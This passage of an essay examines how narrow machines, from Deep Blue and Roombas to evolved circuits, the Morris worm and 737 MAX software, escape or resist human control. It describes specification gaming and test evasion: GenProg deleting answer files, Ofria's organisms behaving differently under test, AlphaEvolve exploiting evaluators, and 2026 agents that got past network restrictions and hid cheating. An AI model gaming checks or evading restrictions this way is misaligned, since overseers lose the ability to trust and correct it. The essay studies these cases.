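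Kasparov demanded printouts of the machine's calculations, and IBM refused to release them during the match. Hoekenga writes that IBM handed them over the day after it ended, but two weeks later Kasparov complained in *Time* that he still did not have the complete set. There is no real evidence of cheating, but the format made the suspicion hard to dispel, because a chess move looks the same whether a computer or a grandmaster chose it. Someone in the locked room, or at the far end of a telephone line, could in principle have replaced the machine's move with a better one, which would have put the machine under more human control than the organisers admitted.

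### Whether the skill was intelligence

The victory also started an argument about what such skill meant. On its website for the matches, IBM answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. Chung-Jen Tan, the team's manager, told Horgan, "This chess project is not AI." In his view, people call a problem AI until they understand it, and after that it is computation. The project had succeeded by treating chess as a calculation, after attempts to imitate human judgement had failed.

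Korf objected in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that IBM's answer seemed to equate AI with simulating human thought. The answer was right by that standard, since no person examines 200 million positions a second, but AI has always included methods that do not resemble human thinking. Researchers developed Deep Blue's core search technique in the 1950s, largely for games such as chess, and Korf argued that it deserved to be called AI at least as much as any other technique. He suspected that IBM avoided the term because AI had a poor reputation. He also thought that avoiding it made the reputation worse, because the field would be left with only its failures if all its successful branches stopped being called AI.

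After the 1996 match, Drew McDermott told his artificial intelligence students that computers were many years from challenging the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), he admitted the mistake and distinguished two reasons for calling the machine unintelligent. One was that it searched "blindly" through millions of positions without understanding them. McDermott rejected this because any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and a single neuron understands nothing either. Grandmasters may compare a position with thousands they have studied, and their choice looks like insight only because they are unaware of the comparison.

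He accepted the other reason, narrowness. Deep Blue could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or discuss the game it had just won. He concluded that it was a "little bit" intelligent in an extremely small area. Narrowness matters much more for control than the first reason does. Deep Blue searched only moves on a board, but an equally blind search could be dangerous if it covered actions in the world.

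In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, built a general argument on the same observation. He argued that there are many kinds of intelligence, rather than a single scale on which machines will eventually pass humans, and that AI systems tend to have very high expertise in one narrow area and none elsewhere. Deep Blue and AlphaGo were two of his examples, and he pointed out that neither could move the pieces on a physical board. He thought the real danger was that people would see a machine win at Go, assume it must be clever in other ways, and trust it with work beyond its abilities. A medical program might then recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it could not diagnose. He argued that such mistakes threaten individuals but not humanity.

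Bundy made an important exception for simple machines that people gave the autonomy to launch weapons of mass destruction, which he said could threaten humanity. He had campaigned against the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 US plan to shoot down Soviet missiles with lasers in space. The system would have had only seconds to respond, too few for a human decision, and he and other computer scientists argued that a false alarm could start the war the system was meant to prevent. Missile-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but people had been able to intervene.

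The exception weakens the title of Bundy's article. If a narrow machine can be catastrophic once it controls weapons, then Deep Blue was safe partly because it was narrow and partly because it controlled nothing. Wiener's war machine supports the same conclusion. Bundy's position is more defensible if he means that a narrow machine will not acquire such powers by itself, since Deep Blue had no representation of anything it might have acquired.

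His argument also does not extend to general-purpose systems. He expected AI to remain a "zoo" of specialised machines, coordinated by people, for the foreseeable future. That forecast no longer holds, because language models can write programs, hold conversations and play some chess, but his case about Deep Blue does not depend on it.

### Stronger programs and odd strategies

GPB's *Supercomputer beat human chess champ 30 years ago* (2026) notes that programs stronger than Deep Blue are now common, even on smartphones. A free program such as Stockfish can beat any human player while running on a phone with no network connection. Almost anyone can therefore use a superhuman chess program offline, and these programs have not made phones any harder to control.

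Being superhuman also does not make a program reliable. Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo came after a brilliant 78th move, which AlphaGo answered with a mistake. Later research found a much more systematic weakness in KataGo, a freely available Go program that is stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, though amateurs could beat it. Its main trick was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the trick without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program.

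The weakness has been hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

These results complicate Bundy's proposal that machines should prevent overtrust by recognising when a task lies outside their expertise and warning the user. KataGo lost at Go, the only task it was built for, and rated its position as winning until shortly before the capture. A narrow system can therefore fail in ways its makers do not foresee, even within its speciality. Here the result was only a lost game, but the same kind of blind spot would matter more in a machine that moves through people's homes.

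## Robot vacuum cleaners before and after they were connected

A robot vacuum cleaner acts directly on its surroundings, in homes with people, pets and furniture, whereas Deep Blue needed a person to move its pieces. The first models had no network connection. Later ones gained cameras, microphones and an internet connection but still only cleaned floors, so comparing them with the first models shows fairly well how connection changes a narrow machine.

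### The Trilobite and the first Roomba

Electrolux, a Swedish appliance maker, presented a prototype in 1997 and put the finished product, the Trilobite, on sale in Sweden in late 2001. *Vacuum Cleaners (Annotated)*, from AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of AI, calls it the first commercial home robot. Electrolux's *World's first automatic vacuum cleaner soon in shops* gives an expected price of 1,500 euros. The Trilobite was 35 centimetres across and used ultrasound to detect walls, chair legs and water bowls. It first followed the walls around the room, which helped it calculate how long the cleaning would take. According to *A robotic vacuum cleaner* (1998), the prototype then moved at random until it had covered about 90% of the floor. Owners laid magnetic strips near stairs to stop it driving over the edge. When its battery ran low, it returned to its charger and then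 went back to finish the room.

The American company iRobot launched the Roomba in September 2002 at about a tenth of that price. *Firm hopes this robot will really clean up* (Bray, 2002) described it as a six-pound battery-powered disk. The most detailed account of its design is *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*, a patent by two of the company's engineers, Jones and Mass. It describes a round machine with two sensors in its front bumper, four infrared sensors pointing down to detect drops, and another infrared sensor on the right side to detect walls. A further sensor registered when a wheel lost contact with the floor.

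The patent's processor had 256 bytes of working memory, plus 16 kilobytes of permanent memory for the program. AI100 lists 512 bytes for the Roomba, so iRobot may have changed the chip before the launch. Samuel's checkers program needed 18 bytes to describe one position, so 256 bytes would have held only 14 positions. The patent lists no radio. It mentions a remote control only as a possible extra, and the processor's serial port was for testing and debugging.

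### How the Roomba cleaned a room

People often advised the Roomba's designers to have the robot remember where it had been and not go there again. Jones (2020), the Roomba's co-inventor, explains in *Don't Fear the Robot* that a robot can do this only if it can measure its position, and around 2000 the sensors for that would have added more than $1,000 to the cost. The Roomba therefore had to clean a room without tracking its position, and it relied largely on random movement, which is slow. Jones and Mass estimate that a randomly moving robot must run about five times as long as one following a perfect path before it is reasonably certain to have covered 98% of an empty room.

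The designers used behaviour-based control, an approach that Rodney Brooks, one of iRobot's three founders, had developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brooks thought that a robot did not need a detailed internal model of its surroundings if it sensed them often enough. MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* quotes his slogan, "The world is its own best model." The control program consists of many small behaviours that all run at once, each turning sensor readings into motor commands. When two commands conflict, a piece of code called an arbiter passes on the one with the higher priority.

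Jones explains this with a robot that has only two behaviours. Cruise ignores all sensors and constantly commands the motors to drive forward. Escape issues no commands until the robot hits something, then commands a turn away from the side of the collision. Escape overrides Cruise, so the robot drives until it bumps into a chair, turns until the bumper is free, and drives on, all without any representation of the chair or a route around it.

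The patent's robot has more behaviours, but they work in the same way.

| Behaviour | What the robot does | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Drives forward at about 0.3 metres a second | A command from any other behaviour |
| Spiral | Circles outward from its starting point | A bump, or a set distance such as 6.3 or 18.5 metres |
| Follow a wall | Keeps the wall close to its right side | A maximum distance, or an obstacle after a minimum distance |
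| Bounce | Turns in a random direction after each bump | Usually 6 to 13 bumps |
| Avoid a drop | Turns away from the edge | Floor under the sensors again |
| Escape | Makes sharp turns or feels its way along an obstacle | Getting free, or shutting down |

The spiral follows the formula r = aθ, where r is the radius of the turn, θ is the total angle the robot has turned through, and a is a constant. For loops 10 centimetres apart, a is 10/(2π), or about 1.6 centimetres per radian. The designers made the spacing between loops narrower than the cleaning head so that the loops overlapped.

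In a typical run, the robot spirals until it hits something, follows the wall for a while, and then alternates between bouncing and wall-following. Bouncing covers open floor well, but it can leave the robot in one room for the whole run if it never happens to find the door, which wall-following helps it do. The robot also keeps a running average of the distance between bumps, giving three-quarters of the weight to the old average and one-quarter to the latest distance. A high average suggests open floor, so the robot may start another spiral.

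Avoiding a drop overrides all of this. If the robot is following a wall and reaches the top of a staircase, the drop sensors stop detecting the floor, and the arbiter immediately gives control of the motors to the behaviour that turns the robot away. Wall-following is still running, but its commands no longer reach the wheels. Once the sensors detect the floor again, wall-following resumes where it left off.

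Jones writes that people who watched a Roomba invariably credited it with intentions and intricate plans. Its working memory held information such as the average distance between bumps, the running time and which behaviour was in control. It could not tell a wall from any other solid obstacle.

### Getting stuck and shutting down

The patent goes into great detail about how the robot could get stuck. It might wedge itself under a sofa, catch its brush in carpet tassels, or climb onto a pile of cords and spin its wheels. If the brush jammed for about a second, the program switched off the brush motor, tried turns after one, four and seven seconds, and restarted the brush after 13. Each jam added to a counter that fell slowly with time, and the robot stopped altogether if the counter rose too high.

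Other failures were no worse. The robot might miss part of a room, run down its battery, or spread a spilled drink across the floor because none of its sensors could recognise one. Nobody could predict its path, since the program picked new directions using approximately random numbers from a timer. But walls and stairs confined it to one floor, and anyone could pick it up. Lifting it would also trigger the wheel sensor, which made the program stop the wheels.

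The Trilobite's return to its charger was a fixed response to low power that Electrolux had built in, though it might look like an attempt to stay alive. A similar rule made Samuel's program drag out a lost game. The Trilobite had no representation of being switched off and no behaviour for preventing it. The Roomba's program even switched the robot off when it could not get free.

### Brooks's case that AI is a tool

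After several prominent people in technology warned about the dangers of AI in 2014, Brooks answered them in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), with the Roomba as one of his main examples. He thought it might have more "volition and intention" than any other robot in the world, because it went out to clean on a schedule and coped with furniture that had moved since its last run. By then it could also detect dirt by the noise in its suction system, and it circled until the noise died down. Yet it did not distinguish people from other obstacles, and it had no concept that houses existed or that their owners wanted them clean.

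Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them, and hands or other tools that could outdo theirs. He expected these to take centuries to develop, and thought that 30 years might, with luck, produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) argued that others expected it sooner because they saw a program do one task well and assumed it had the general competence of a person who could do the same. A person who can describe a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy can also point to the baby and would know how to pick it up. An image-recognition program of that time might produce the same description without being able to do either, and might also apply it to a collage of baby parts. Brooks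 made the same point about chess programs, which could beat anyone but could not explain why a move was good. KataGo's failure to recognize that its stones were surrounded, discovered years later, fits his argument well.

Jones reached a similar conclusion from the economics of robots. Every commercially successful robot he knew of was the simplest and cheapest solution to some problem, with no spare computation that it "might use to contemplate world domination". This was true of a machine with 256 bytes of memory, but the argument is weaker when processors are cheap, because a powerful general-purpose model could become the simplest way to build a robot that does many household jobs.

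Brooks was right about the Roomba, but his argument is mainly against the idea of malevolent machines, and a machine can do serious harm without malevolence. Wiener's war machine could destroy a country with no information about people. The Roomba could safely respond to a person as it did to a chair leg because it weighed six pounds and moved at a slow walking pace, whereas a truck with the same control program would kill people.

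Brooks's distinction between performance and competence is also less reassuring than it seems. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without knowing it was playing a game, and an agent that breaks into a computer does the same damage whether or not it understands computers as a person does. The agents in the 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face had only software tools, no hands, and they tried to hide their cheating. They may not have met all of Brooks's conditions, but they came uncomfortably close to some of them twelve years after he predicted that meeting them would take centuries.

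Brooks has revised some of his views but has kept this one largely intact. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that he had expected a big new development in AI around 2023 but had no idea it would be large language models. He now thinks that developers must surround such models with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in" before releasing them. That is more cautious than telling everyone to relax, although his main worry is that the models produce plausible falsehoods. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, he still expected no robot before 2050 to have any real idea of its own existence, or to understand people's existence as a six-year-old does.

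### Cameras, microphones and strangers

In the first widely reported privacy scandal, users lost control of images their robots had recorded, although nobody else had broken into the robots or taken control of them. Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review in December 2022 that the magazine had obtained 15 screenshots from test versions of a Roomba, including one of a woman on a toilet. The robots had recorded the images in 2020. iRobot was collecting pictures to teach its robots to recognise household objects, and sent them to a company whose contract workers labelled them. Some of those workers, in Venezuela, posted images in private online groups. iRobot said that it had never sold these modified robots and that the people using them had agreed to the recording.

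In May 2024, intruders took control of robots made by the Chinese company Ecovacs. That October, Australia's ABC News reported cases in several US cities. In Minnesota, a lawyer named Daniel Swenson found that a stranger was using his robot's camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot, but it began moving again and a voice shouted racist abuse through its speaker. Swenson stopped it by switching the robot off. Ecovacs blamed passwords stolen from other services. Few cases are known, and there is no reliable total.

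The flaw in the Romo, a robot vacuum made by the Chinese drone company DJI, exposed far more machines. According to Fortune (2026), a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that identified him as the robot's owner. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries. They apparently checked that a token was genuine without properly checking which robot it belonged to.

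Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that Azdoufal could access camera feeds, microphone audio, maps and status data. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) adds internet addresses that roughly showed where the owners lived. Azdoufal reported the problem instead of exploiting it.

His access did not depend on how well the robots could clean or navigate. A Romo's abilities did not change when the servers accepted his token, but a stranger could now use them. How much an intruder could gain from a connection also depended on the robot's equipment. The first Roomba had no camera or microphone, so an intruder who somehow gave it a radio link could have learned little more than how often it bumped into things.

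Connection also let a single mistake affect thousands of vacuums at once. One faulty check on DJI's servers exposed about 7,000 Romos, whereas someone tampering with that many of the first Roombas would have had to get into 7,000 homes. A person still had to send the commands to the Romos, and the hijacking did not spread from robot to robot, as a self-spreading program would have. Making the robots less intelligent would not have prevented this kind of hijacking.

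### Repairs from a distance

The connection that exposed the Romos also let DJI protect them. According to a report by The Verge, reposted by Digitpatrox, Azdoufal tried to take over a journalist's Romo in a demonstration, but he could no longer drive it, see through its camera or listen through its microphone because DJI had already restricted that access. He could still retrieve other data. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company had found the flaw itself in late January, before two outside researchers reported it, and later fixed it completely without owners having to do anything. DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. The statement does not say how many robots were affected, so the figure of nearly 7,000 relies on Azdoufal's account.

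The first Roomba's program was stored in its processor's permanent memory. If iRobot had discovered a dangerous fault after the launch, it could not have fixed the robots already in people's homes over a network. A manufacturer that can update every robot remotely can correct such a fault quickly, but it could also disable a robot against its owner's wishes, in which case the owner would lose control to the manufacturer rather than to a hacker.

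People can also come to depend on remote control. Brooks gives the example of Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco in December 2025. When a power cut disabled traffic lights, many of the cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm what they should do. The connection worked, but there were too few staff to keep up with the requests, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

By contrast, Brooks's latest company, Robust AI, has no remote control over its warehouse robots, and some customers allow the robots no outside connection at all. Anyone nearby can grab a robot and redirect it. Physical control like this is hard for someone far away to take over, and it works well when the people nearby can see what is going wrong.

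A hijacked vacuum cleaner is harder to detect. Its owner can still pick it up or switch it off, but a stranger who only watches through the camera may give no sign of being there. Like Wiener's operator, the owner then has a working off switch but does not know when to use it.

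## Evolved circuits that found an unplanned channel

Calling a machine offline assumes that somebody knows every channel connecting it to the outside. The makers of robot vacuum cleaners knew which models had a radio, and the organisers of the chess matches knew what their cables carried. Two experiments by researchers at the University of Sussex give good reason to doubt that such knowledge is always complete. In each, a computer searched for a small electronic circuit to do a single job, and some of the circuits it found depended on physical effects that nobody had planned for.

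### Breeding a circuit

Adrian Thompson's 1996 experiment used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of many small cells. A computer sets what each cell does, and which neighbours it exchanges signals with, by writing bits into the chip's memory. The experiment used a ten-by-ten corner of the chip (Thompson 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). Each cell took 18 bits, so a string of 1,800 bits described a complete circuit, and there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible strings. None of them could damage the chip, so the evolutionary search could try any of them.

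The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and zero for the other. An engineer would normally add a clock or some timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, which is very roughly 100,000 times shorter than one cycle of the tones. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The search was a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It started with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the chip, played the circuit ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, five at each frequency, and measured the output. In essence, the score was:

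score = |average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz|

The algorithm then produced the next 50 strings. It copied the best string unchanged and chose the parents of the other 49 by rank, so that the best string averaged twice as many offspring as one in the middle. Most offspring combined pieces of two parents. The algorithm also flipped random bits, 2.7 per string on average, before the tests began again. Thompson ran 5,000 generations, or 250,000 tests. At five seconds each, the tests took about two weeks, and he worked on a different project during that time.

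Thompson had already added two calibration constants to the score so that a circuit that simply connected its input to its output scored zero. Without them, a small quirk in the measurements gave such a circuit a score slightly above zero, and the search could get stuck there.

### Cells with no wire to the output

The best of the first 50 circuits held its output at 5 volts whatever the tone. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 2,550, the best circuit produced waveforms that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100.

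To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and left it fixed if the circuit performed as well as before. Only 32 of the 100 cells proved necessary, and some of those had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these cells made the circuit much worse, even though no neighbour used its output. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced neighbouring parts through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives electromagnetic coupling as the answer, which goes further than Thompson's evidence.

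A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplify strongly. Digital designers follow rules that keep the transistors fully on or fully off, so they can treat each gate's output as a 0 or a 1 and ignore everything in between. Thompson deliberately left those rules out of the search. The wiring diagram of the final circuit was accurate, but it omitted some of the ways the cells affected one another. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeats the experiment with modern hardware and presents another evolved circuit that distinguishes tones.

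### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell built a board with about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect plug-in components in any combination. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a search for a way to connect ten transistors as an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady repeating signal, at 25 kHz. Oscillators normally use a capacitor for timing, and Layzell wanted to do without one. Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so a search that rewarded only oscillation had nothing to build on. He therefore gave points for any strong output, even noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was:

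score = a + k × (f_min ÷ f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency and *k* is a constant. The lowest and highest frequencies come from 20 readings taken over two milliseconds. A steady signal near 25 kHz makes the second part of the score large, wherever the signal comes from.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency jumped about. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals stayed steady just long enough for the circuits to pass the two-millisecond test. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody held a hand near the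 board.

Layzell had expected one stray signal, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, which could have been mistaken for oscillation. He therefore scored circuits with output below 60 Hz only on the strength of that output, but the search found a different outside signal.

Other circuits came to depend on the laboratory's equipment. Some from earlier experiments worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell described his reaction to the radio as "a mixture of respect and humor".

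### Loopholes in software

Bird, Layzell and colleagues (2003) explain in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* why a simulation would not have produced the radio. A programmer has to specify every way the simulated surroundings can affect the simulated device, so a search can only recombine what the programmer has included. If nobody includes radio waves, the device cannot evolve to receive them. On this argument, a search is much more secure in a simulation than on physical hardware.

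A simulation is also a program on a real computer, and its bugs, files and limited memory can all affect the score. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 first-hand stories about evolutionary searches, and several involve such effects. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin held a contest for programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by immediately requesting a move an enormous distance away. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed. In another case, GenProg, an evolutionary program for repairing faulty software, scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The test then had nothing to compare against, so it gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

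The radio circuit only received a signal, but these two programs changed something outside their task, which matters more for loss of control. Neither needed unusual physical effects. The tic-tac-toe player used the ordinary channel for moves, and the repair candidate could delete the files because nobody had prevented it. These stories are poor evidence of how often this happens, since Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising.

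Many cases of specification gaming involve no unplanned channel. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but on average it scored 20% more than human players without needing to finish the race. As in give-away checkers, the agent learned successfully, but the score rewarded the wrong behavior. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, which gives points for steps toward a goal, and warns that such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based reward gives points for progress and takes them back when progress is lost, so going in a circle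 earns nothing.

The problem persists in newer searches that use language models. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model proposes changes to programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems and found that it sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluators (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), AlphaEvolve was supposed to find a quantity that falls as a geometric procedure makes progress. In the first few runs, some candidates relied on signals such as a running count of the objects the procedure had created, which works rather like a clock. Most of the project's time went into redesigning the test until it matched the mathematical goal.

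### How far the argument from hidden channels goes

One reading of the two circuit experiments is that isolation is reliable only against channels the designer has identified. The radio is good evidence for this, because Layzell was a specialist who had looked for stray signals and still missed one from computers in the same laboratory. Experts could presumably also overlook a channel in a data centre, which is far more complex than a circuit with ten transistors.

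Bird and Layzell say that a device can acquire a new sensor only if it is in the physical world, its parts have no fixed roles, and those parts respond to many kinds of stimulus. A finished computer meets the first condition but largely fails the second, because its manufacturer designed the gates to behave only as 0s and 1s, and a program cannot normally rewire them. The experiments therefore do not show that a chess program on a sealed computer might start picking up radio signals.

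The argument applies to a more capable system only if its software can produce or detect some physical effect, and sending anything out would also require a receiver that responds. The system would also have to find the channel. Thompson's search used 250,000 measurements on a real chip and rewarded tiny improvements. His earlier attempts failed when the test recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold. A system trying to get a message out of a sealed room would seldom get such helpful feedback, though one that knew electronics well might work out a channel without it. Overlooked channels in software seem a more immediate concern, since the agents that got around OpenAI's network restrictions in 2026 had only software tools.

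### What the search lacked

The other reading is that these experiments have little to do with escape. Lehman and colleagues point out that evolution has neither foresight nor intentions, so it cannot plan in the way implied by Jason Lohn, who led a NASA group that evolved antennas, when he told Salon that "Evolution is sneaky". Thompson's algorithm worked with strings and scores. The computer reset the chip before every test, so a circuit could not carry anything over from the previous test. The strings preserved what had worked but did not describe the laboratory or anyone in it. A radio circuit was scored over two milliseconds, and the signal gave it no benefit afterwards.

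The unplanned effects also made the circuits less able to work in other conditions or on other hardware. Thompson's circuit worked across the ten-degree temperature range it was exposed to during the search, but it made errors when he heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Moving it to another part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%, although another 100 generations restored perfect performance. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded an evolved oscillator onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. Software can copy itself to other computers because they are much alike, whereas these circuits depended on the peculiarities of one chip.

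This reading is reassuring about a more capable system only if that system also lacks lasting goals, memory and any use for what it finds. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could find a channel in one session and use it in another. One of Lehman and colleagues' stories also suggests that a system can defeat a safeguard without foresight.

Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations, and wanted to keep them from evolving to copy faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly outside it. Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs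 as the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so many still passed. He finally succeeded by tracking each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to a system working against correction, but none of the organisms represented Ofria or his purpose. His test removed only the organisms that copied themselves quickly during it, and fast copying remained an advantage outside the test. The same pattern could arise in a more capable system if its training penalised a behaviour only when a test detected it and the behaviour was still rewarded elsewhere. Ofria could still switch off the computer at any time, and the organisms could copy themselves only inside it.

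## The Morris worm, the Boeing 737 MAX and drones without a radio link

The Morris worm, which copied itself across the Internet in November 1988, could not evolve as Ofria's digital organisms could, yet it disrupted most of the major research centres in the United States within hours. Few people would call the worm intelligent, and the same is true of the flight software involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and much of the software that lets a drone finish an attack after losing its radio link. The worm had open network access but controlled nothing dangerous, whereas the aircraft software and the drones could kill people without a network. Comparing these cases therefore helps separate the effects of network access from the effects of controlling something dangerous.

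### A worm that outran its author

A worm is a program that runs on its own and sends working copies of itself to other computers. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, wrote one to show how poor network security was. According to the Second Circuit's judgment in his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention and to use too little computing time to interfere with other work. He released it on 2 November 1988 from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell.

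The Internet then linked about 60,000 computers. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, explains that each copy of the worm searched its host's files for the addresses of other machines. It broke into them through flaws in two common programs, one for delivering mail and one for looking up users. It also guessed passwords, and some sites reported that it quickly found more than half of theirs. Some machines let users of another machine log in without a password, and the worm used this too. Once inside, it installed 99 lines of code that fetched the rest of the program, and the new copy began looking for machines to infect. The worm could run on only two families of computer.

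Morris had no use for a second copy on the same machine, and many copies would slow the machine down until somebody noticed, so he made the worm check whether a computer already had one. But administrators could have defeated this check by programming their machines to answer "yes" falsely. According to the court, Morris made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes". In Spafford's account, one copy in seven instead became "immortal" and never checked for others, while an ordinary copy that met another might quit, but only after a long spell of guessing passwords. On either account, copies piled up on any machine that the worm reached repeatedly.

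Morris had underestimated how often that would happen. One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts overnight from computers at Cornell. If one in seven of 225 attempts left a permanent copy, a machine would end up with about 32 copies, all trying to infect others. Princeton's main computer crashed, and at the University of Utah the average number of programs waiting to run on one machine rose to 100, compared with fewer than 10 normally at that hour.

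The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers. According to *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), a US General Accounting Office report, this figure reportedly came from somebody applying MIT's estimated infection rate of 10% to the whole Internet, although the proportion of vulnerable machines varied between sites. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total at 1,000 to 3,000, which seems more credible, though nobody made an official count. The worm destroyed no files, and the main harm was lost time, but computer experts thought that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files. The worm did not reach classified government systems, which were physically separate from the Internet.

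Morris intended to enter other people's computers, so the incident began as misuse, and a jury convicted him. It became a loss of control because he did not foresee how fast the worm would multiply and could not stop it. Shutting down a computer killed the copy running on it, and Morris had counted on this because computers of the time typically shut down every week or two. But a restarted computer could catch the worm again from another one, so people had to repair many separately managed computers at roughly the same time. The network created this difficulty by letting a simple program spread.

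### The network as a channel for repairs

When Morris realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 the next morning, Sudduth anonymously posted brief instructions for stopping the worm. By then the worm had overloaded so many machines and connections that the warning did not spread for well over 24 hours.

Many sites had disconnected most of their computers to protect them. Hoy and colleagues found that this worked in the short run but made it harder to tell people about the fixes. Researchers at Berkeley had published a first set of countermeasures by 5 a.m. on 3 November. At 8:18, Spafford forwarded their warning to other administrators, but his message took nearly 13 hours to reach the University of Maryland.

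Even so, the researchers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere who defeated the worm relied heavily on the network it was clogging, using it to exchange findings and distribute repairs. Most sites had removed the worm after two days. Decades later, DJI also used a network to repair its vacuum cleaners remotely, which was much easier because one company ran the servers.

People can therefore also use a network to intervene, and cutting it off makes that harder. In 1988, the worm and the repairs competed for the same machines and connections. When they couldn't rely on the network, some researchers used the telephone. An emergency channel is much more dependable if the system it is meant to stop cannot clog it.

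### One sensor and a repeated command

The software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), did only one job. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, and under some conditions they tended to push its nose up. If the nose rises too far, the wings can stall, meaning they lose lift. MCAS countered the upward push by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

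According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS became active only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were fully retracted, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air) exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the nose-down movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

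The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, which Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes, Boeing designed MCAS to rely on only one of them. A single faulty sensor could therefore start the cycle and keep it going, because lowering the nose did not correct the false reading.

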